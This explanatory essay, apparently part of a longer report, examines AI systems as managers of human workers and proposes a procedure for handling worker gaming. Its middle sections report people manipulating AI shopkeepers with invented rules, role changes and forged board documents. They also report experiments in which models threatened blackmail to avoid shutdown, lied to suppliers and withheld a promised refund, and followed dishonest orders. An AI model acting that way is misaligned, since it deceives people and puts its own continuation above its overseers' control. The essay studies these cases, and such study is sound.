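Other workers called having an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", Ynetnews reports. In Stockholm, the barista said his pay was good but Mona messaged him at all hours of the night and regularly asked him to cover purchases himself. Fortune (2026) reports that the café had nevertheless passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. We can't tell from a few people how staff generally feel about AI managers, and these workers' guaranteed pay made a bad manager easier to tolerate.

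Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' chief executive, blamed the shop's losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. The balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months. But rent, at $7,500 a month, came to $37,500, almost as much as the entire loss, so a stricter manager with the same slow-selling stock might not have done much better.

### Would another model have fired the worker?

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. It also tested them on Luna's next decision, whether to hire a replacement who had missed the first interview. TechFeed gives the results.

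| Decision | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the late worker | Four models said yes every time; GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
| Hire the replacement | Yes in all 21 runs |
| Hire, after a reminder of the dismissed worker's conduct | Check references first in 18 of 21 runs |
| Hire after a trial shift, with no referee reached | Yes in 17 of 21 runs |

The more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently, and the older GPT-4o did so in only 20% of runs. Petersson worries that developers are training models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals. The replays are weak evidence for a trend, since a model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time. A stronger model may also be better at following a hint that the employee should be dismissed. The models didn't seem ruthless in hiring, where they kept giving a doubtful applicant another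 chance.

After a reminder didn't work, Andon Labs required at least one reference before hiring. Luna couldn't get one, so the applicant did not get the job.

The company also tested whether models side with employees or the business when their interests conflict. According to LobsterBlog, GLM 5.2 sided with employees 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. Two shops with the same handbook could therefore treat their staff quite differently because they use different models.

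The model managing a shop can also change while the rules stay the same. The Star says Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal, but Stan says it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December its tablet showed the name Claude Fable 5.2, according to KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. A newer model may forget less, but workers who had learned what the old one would accept would have to start again.

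### How people talked an AI shopkeeper round

Anthropic and Andon Labs had already seen how easily people could influence Claude. In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic's own report, employees haggling by chat talked Claudius into numerous discount codes and got some goods free, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. Claudius said it would end the discounts but was offering them again within days.

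Anthropic later gave Claudius newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. In a second report, in December 2025, Anthropic said discounts had fallen by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Cash was of limited use as a supervisor because it had the same weakness as Claudius. Anthropic had more success with procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

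The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom. One journalist persuaded it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another invented a company compliance rule, and the machine cut its prices to zero. When Andon Labs added an AI chief executive there too, a journalist used forged board documents to suspend its authority. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the machine ended more than $1,000 in the red and that Anthropic's agents needed substantial human support even with their new tools.

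These people were customers and testers. They could try one absurd story after another for fun, and a failed attempt had no consequences for them. A worker who lies to a manager risks their job, and the manager may be able to check the story against attendance records or camera footage. But a worker also has more to gain, and months to learn what works. Some of the same softness did extend to staff, since Luna paid above market rates and raised its offers when applicants asked for more.

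The forged documents are the more worrying precedent for workplaces. A worker might forge a message from head office or a doctor's note. A human manager can fall for these too, but might recognise the head of personnel's voice or phone to check. An AI manager could also check, if somebody has given it a reliable way to do so.

Success with such a manager can also depend on luck. RetailWire reports that Luna gave one customer a free sweatshirt for a promised YouTube video. When an NBC News reporter made the same offer for a candle, Luna refused. If Luna handled shift requests that way, two workers with the same excuse might get different answers.

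Despite Claudius's losses, the Project Vend researchers thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". They argued, as Billy Perrigo reported in TIME, that such a manager would only have to match human performance at a lower cost.

### Obeying and lying to an AI boss

The experiments closest to this question used simpler machines than Luna. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel Maréchal (2022) had 866 people report the results of coin tosses for money, either to a person or to a machine. Participants could earn more by lying, and nobody else could see the coins. They cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine, and giving the machine human features did not reduce the cheating. Those inclined to cheat also preferred to report to a machine.

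In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott (2023) found that people followed unethical instructions less often from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The researchers link this to people seeing less of a mind in the AI. This attitude could protect workers or customers from bad orders, but it might also make people less willing to follow good ones.

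Neither set of experiments involved people whose livelihood depended on the supervisor, and neither tested whether people are more likely to appeal a machine's decision. A conversational manager might also seem to have more of a mind than the supervisors in those studies did, though apparently not to the employee who called Luna a near non-entity.

### What developers forbid

If an employer told a language-model manager to frighten or mislead staff, the model's training would be one obstacle. Anthropic's constitution, which it uses to train Claude's behavior, tells Claude to treat a business that deploys it rather like a fairly trusted employer. The business can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the business says, Claude should not manipulate users against their interests by threatening them, creating false urgency or exploiting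 their emotions. It should also refuse to help the business illegally discriminate against users or illegally collect their data.

In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson complains that the constitution "doesn't include anything around AIs being employers of humans". Its general rules, such as the rule against manipulating anyone, still apply. But some of its specific protections are for users, and it's unclear whether an employee counts as one. A shop assistant who messages Luna about a shift looks like a user, but one whom Luna watches on camera and then writes a rule about looks more like a bystander. Claude owes bystanders honesty and consideration, but less than it owes users.

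OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions so that OpenAI's own rules override those of a business, which generally override a user's. The late-2025 version prohibits using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. An AI manager that invented a deadline to get someone to accept a shift would be hard to reconcile with this. Both documents would allow a truthful warning about lateness.

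Tests of whether models obey such rules have mostly looked at other roles. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, 16 models from several developers handled email at fictional companies. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and the threats were meant to protect the model, not to help the employer. Developers have since replaced these models, but the experiment shows that a model can threaten someone at work without being told to.

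Pressure to make money can also lead to deception. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending business in which it had instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. The model promised a customer a refund but did not pay it, and it lied to suppliers. The model may have realised that it was in a simulation, where no real customer would lose money.

An employer might also order the model to be dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people delegate tasks in which false reports earned more money. Language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were much more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a prohibition to the prompt reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. A supervisor at Amazon might refuse an order to falsify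 workers' hours. An employer that replaces supervisors with software loses that check unless the software also refuses such orders.

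## How an AI manager could detect, tolerate and respond to gaming

Luna overlooked lateness until people reminded it of its own rules, while Uber's fraud software suspended drivers before anyone had heard their side. An AI manager needs to enforce rules without making either mistake. Wikipedia editors, fishing villages, pilots and a trade union have each worked out part of a method for doing this, and some researchers have asked gig workers to design their own.

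### How Wikipedia's editors restrained a bot

In 2010 Wikipedia tested ClueBot NG, a program that removed suspected vandalism from articles within seconds and sent a warning to whoever wrote it. *When Bots Evaluate Humans*, a study by Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and colleagues in MIS Quarterly (January 2026), analyses weeks of public debate over whether to approve the bot. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026), editors' objections led the developers to refine the bot's rules, limit its authority and create formal ways to challenge it. Editors couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do.

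Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) records part of that debate. The developers had already halved the maximum share of good edits the bot could remove, from 0.5% to 0.25%. One editor calculated that if a tenth of all edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60% of them, 1 in 28 of its removals is a mistake, or about 90 a day. Most of the people affected were newcomers, and the editor feared that they would not come back if their first contribution was removed in three seconds. Another person, whose edit the bot had wrongly removed, found the procedure for reporting mistakes so daunting that they ignored it.

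One of the developers thought the error rate was acceptable because the bot saved volunteers' time, and saw no consensus for lowering it. About two hours after writing this, the developer lowered it anyway, to roughly 0.1%, and later explained that arguing about it took too long. The bot then caught less vandalism. The change would spare 60% of the good edits that the bot used to delete. But if the bot's catch rate fell by half, to 30%, about 1 in 34 removals would still be wrong, so each removal would be hardly more trustworthy than before.

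The bot had another limit that could suit a workplace. It never removed the same person's edits to the same article twice in one day, so an honest editor could make the edit again. The developers accepted that some vandals would succeed on their second attempt.

A courier can't redo a lost week's work so easily. Wikipedia's editors also argued in public with the people who had built the bot, and a committee of fellow volunteers had the final say. Few workers have anything similar. Nearly everyone in the debate wanted less vandalism, whereas workers and employers often disagree about the goal, such as how fast people should work.

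### Small penalties first

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations without ruining them. In 1990 she listed eight features that these communities tended to have. One was graduated sanctions, meaning small penalties for first or minor offences and larger ones for repeated or serious offences. Ostrom thought a small fine was enough to remind someone who had broken a rule in an emergency, while a heavy one might turn that person against the rules. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies and found good support for her list.

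Platforms that move from a warning to a temporary block and then to a ban already use graduated sanctions. But in the communities Ostrom studied, most people affected by a rule could help change it, and the monitors were users or answered to users. A platform that copies only the escalating penalties leaves out features that may have made people accept them. There is also less reason to expect restraint from drivers than from fishers, because overfishing damages a stock that fishers depend on, while a driver who fakes a location mostly takes work from strangers.

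### Reporting one's own mistakes

American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, set up this reporting system in 1976. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, the investigation of a 1974 airline crash had revealed that people in aviation weren't sharing information. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and publishes what it learns. A regulation quoted by NASA (2021) forbids the FAA to use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

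Pilots who file a report can also avoid a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, and AOPA notes that they often file for this reason. The conditions NASA lists include that the violation was inadvertent and that the FAA had not found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years. Boldmethod, a flight-training site, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports. This shows that people will admit mistakes when they have protection and something to gain, but not how many accidents the reports prevented.

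Gaming is deliberate by definition, so a waiver like the pilots' wouldn't cover it. A workplace version of the pilots' system could collect reports of frozen scanners and wrong maps, but to learn about tricks as well, it would have to protect workers who admit to harmless ones. Reporters would also be harder to keep anonymous. If only one picker in a warehouse has a printer on her cart, removing her name from a report about reprinted barcodes wouldn't hide her identity.

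### What UPS drivers negotiated

The Teamsters union's contract with the American delivery company UPS limits how the company can use tracking data. The previous contract restricted when UPS could discharge drivers based solely on this data. Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023) extends that restriction to other employees and to penalties short of discharge. According to a summary by the Teamsters (2023), UPS may use driver-facing sensors only to train new drivers, and must prove to the union that it has disabled driver-facing cameras.

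The contract also covers technology that UPS hasn't introduced yet. Before making a significant change, the company has to give the union written details at least 45 days ahead of a joint meeting. It can't make the change until after that meeting, except in an emergency. Disputes go to a joint committee and then to the grievance procedure. Workers therefore get a say before the software arrives, which California's new laws don't give them.

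Earlier wording shows how such a limit can fail. Teamsters for Democratic Union, a reform group within the union, complains in *Technology Harassment and "Dishonesty"* that UPS could still fire people on tracking data alone if it accused them of dishonesty. Employers can describe most gaming as dishonest, so this exception removes the protection when workers need it most.

Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology* describes the case of Ron Revels, a UPS driver of 21 years. He entered a one-hour lunch break in his handheld computer, realised he would miss deliveries to businesses, and went back to work early. UPS fired him after it noticed activity on the device during his break. The account comes from a group campaigning for stronger rules, but if it is accurate, asking Revels one question and checking his deliveries could have explained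 the activity.

Workers also need a way to check that a company is keeping its promises. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a partisan outlet, alleges that UPS's dashcams breach the contract because they have an inward-facing lens. The contract allows such a lens if UPS has disabled it, which a driver can't tell by looking. Couriers who count as self-employed usually have no union to negotiate such protections.

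### Systems that workers helped to design

Some workers have built tools to monitor the people who manage them. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences* (2023) describes Turkopticon, a browser plug-in for people who do small online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It shows workers' reviews of each client beside that client's tasks, so other workers can avoid clients who pay badly or reject good work. Many workers adopted it, but it didn't give them a say in Amazon's rules.

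Other researchers have invited workers to help design the management system. The same paper cites workshops with British cycle couriers, and its own sessions included two other groups with an interest in gig work. Binns and colleagues list other projects, including the Workers' Observatory, in which workers and researchers study work data together. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, recommends that platforms pay workers to take part in design and allow complaints to be passed from a chatbot to a person.

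These projects can reveal problems that a designer wouldn't notice, such as a map that puts a restaurant's door on the wrong street. But the platform decides whether to adopt a workshop's proposals. Workers who help design a detector also learn how it works, so the platform may have to keep some thresholds secret even from them.

### A procedure to try

An AI manager could combine these ideas in the following procedure. Most of them come from settings unlike paid work, so an employer should test the procedure at a few sites before relying on it.

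1. Check for measurement error. The AI manager compares the suspicious record with a separate source, such as a maintenance log. It also checks whether others have the same problem, because if twelve pickers stop scanning in the same minute, the conveyor has probably stopped.
2. Ask the worker. The AI manager shows them the record and asks what happened, without accusing them or pretending to have proof. Anyone who would rather talk to a person can do so.
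3. Judge the harm to others. It estimates who lost money, time or safety, and how much.
4. Repair the measure. If honest work scores badly, or if a trick saves effort at nobody's expense, the rule should change. The AI manager can suggest how, but managers and workers' representatives should agree on anything that affects pay or pace.
5. Only then consider a sanction. The worker must have deliberately broken a rule that was clear beforehand, and must also have harmed someone or carried on after a warning. A person decides, starting with the mildest penalty likely to work.

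The AI manager may clear a worker by itself but may not punish one, even informally, such as by quietly sending a courier fewer good orders. If someone could get hurt before the case is decided, it may pause the worker's account, but a person should review the pause the same day, and the worker should receive their usual pay until that review.

The person who decides needs access to the evidence and the authority to reject the recommendation, and must not have helped prepare it. Workers also need to know who that person is. Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation contributed to the California report on workplace surveillance, told Lansing that some workers had lost their jobs and couldn't find out whom to appeal to. California's SB 947 requires the notice to a disciplined employee to include a human contact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026).

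A company could test the procedure by introducing it at randomly chosen warehouses and having outside auditors count stock errors, wrongful penalties and cases of harm to colleagues, both at those warehouses and at others. If harmful gaming increased, or if workers refused to answer the AI manager's questions, the procedure would need to change.

### Data to leave alone and orders to refuse

The AI manager should collect data to detect gaming only if the data could help answer one of the procedure's questions and nothing less intrusive would work. A handover code passes this test, but a camera that looks for signs of guilt doesn't, because a nervous face doesn't show whether a location was false, and innocent people also get nervous when a machine questions them. The AI manager also doesn't need private chats, union membership, off-duty locations or information about a worker's debts. EU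 law already bars platforms from processing much of this data, and an AI manager should follow the same limits where the law is weaker.

A worker asked "why did you stop scanning?" may have to reveal medical information to answer honestly. The worker should be able to give the details to a person, who then tells the AI manager only that the gap is excused.

An AI manager should refuse to falsify hours, invent evidence, threaten someone for rejecting unsafe work, or identify organisers so that the employer can punish them. It should tell the employer what it won't do and why. Secretly altering records in a worker's favour would also be dishonest, and nobody could then trust the records.

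The AI manager should pass instructions that are doubtful, but not plainly wrong, to a person. For example, an employer might tell it to enforce a rule that managers have ignored for a year, or to discipline a worker for an absence that the worker says the AI manager approved. In the second case the AI manager is effectively a witness, and its memory may be unreliable, given how much Luna forgot.

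### The picker with the printed barcodes

Suppose an AI manager notices that a picker scanned two shelves 40 metres apart within two seconds. She would have had to travel at 72 km/h, so unless the warehouse map is wrong, she wasn't at both shelves. The AI manager should ask her how she made the scans and have someone count the contents of a few of her containers.

If the count is right and she collected everything in one trip before scanning, she has mainly saved herself some walking. Her inflated rate could still make colleagues look slow, but the warehouse can fix that by no longer ranking them against one another. It could also let pickers confirm several items at once, with a check at the end to catch errors. Nobody needs to punish her, but she should stop using the printed codes until that check exists.

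If the containers are missing items, other people have to find those items and customers wait. A warning would then be reasonable, followed by a heavier penalty if she carried on.

### The drivers who log off together

The drivers in the airport car park aren't sending a false signal, because they really are offline. The AI manager shouldn't question them one by one about why they logged off, since some may be protesting and others going home. It can see from the prices and waiting times that passengers are worse off, and should report this to a person who can talk to the drivers' representatives.

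The platform can also change the price formula. If 100 drivers go offline for two minutes, the number available falls to zero, but the average over the last ten minutes falls only to 80. A surge price based on that average would rise much less. It would also respond more slowly to a real shortage, such as one caused by a sudden storm, so passengers might wait longer. Paying drivers for time spent in the queue would address one of their reasons for logging off.

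Penalizing workers for coordinated log-offs is hard to justify unless the platform has clearly banned the practice and the law allows the ban. Even then, a person should decide, because software that can't distinguish a protest from a trick might punish workers for exercising a legal right.

### The courier who lends out an account

A failed face check may mean that someone else is using the courier's account, and nobody has checked whether that person is safe to send to customers. The AI manager should therefore pause the account before it asks for an explanation. It had no reason to pause the picker's or the drivers' accounts first. Because the failed check may be a mistake, a person should quickly compare the photos or speak to the courier by video.

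The explanation still matters, because a thief may have taken over the account or the contract may allow a substitute. The platform could make honest substitution easier by vetting a named stand-in within a day. But a courier who knowingly rented the account to an unlicensed driver has exposed strangers to a risk they couldn't see, and a person could reasonably close the account for a first offence.

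### Objections

This leniency does reward cheats a little. Suppose a faked location earns a courier $20 a week and the platform has a one-in-four chance of catching it each week. A courier who stops at the first warning will have gained $80 on average. After that, continuing to cheat would still earn $20 a week, but a one-in-four chance of losing a week's pay of $900 means an average loss of $225. If 200 couriers cheated until their first warning, they would gain $16,000 in total, compared with the roughly $265,000 that honest workers lost in the earlier example of suspensions based on false flags. The argument fails if a banned courier can return under a new name and get another warning, so mild penalties depend on good identity checks.

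Review also takes time and money. The detector in that example flagged 484 of 10,000 workers. If automatic checks cleared half of them and a reviewer spent 30 minutes on each of the others, the review would take 121 hours and, at $40 an hour, cost about $4,840, or 48 cents per worker. Running the detector every week would cost about $250,000 a year, so an employer would have good reason to run it less often or use a more accurate one. On Wikipedia, ClueBot NG's three operators also lacked the time to answer every report, so they sent the reports to a page where other volunteers could classify them.

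Human reviewers may approve whatever the software recommends. An employer can check for this by comparing how often they uphold flags with how often the detector is right. If about 60% of flagged workers are innocent, reviewers who uphold 95% of the flags are catching few of the detector's mistakes. The employer can also slip old cases with known answers into the queue, and have reviewers read the worker's explanation before they see the recommendation.

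Reviewers also need evidence about the specific event that was flagged. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) tells employers that California's law requires information from outside the automated system, although the signed text doesn't clearly require a separate source. Bot Mutiny lists managers' evaluations, peer reviews and personnel files as examples of supporting information. None of these would show whether a conveyor stopped on a particular day, and a poor personnel file might even lead a reviewer to believe a false flag.

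Workers may reasonably hesitate to confide in a system their employer owns. The employer could promise never to use an explanation to open a new case, except where someone is in danger. But a company can change its policy, and workers lack the federal regulation and outside agency that protect pilots. The promise would be more credible if it were in a union contract and a union or another independent body held the reports. Until then, the AI manager should tell workers which people can read their answers, and nobody should treat silence as an admission.

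Some people hold that no AI should manage people, because a worker is owed a boss who can understand their situation and answer for what happens to them. The procedure partly meets this objection by leaving punishment to a person, but software would still assign the work, set the pace and decide whom to question. Human bosses have favourites and make mistakes too, but workers can reasonably prefer a person they can confront. An employer could respect that preference by using the AI only to check records and find evidence in a worker's defence, while a human manager directs the work. Workers should also be able to reject an AI manager through bargaining, which goes further than the notice and meetings that the Teamsters won at UPS.
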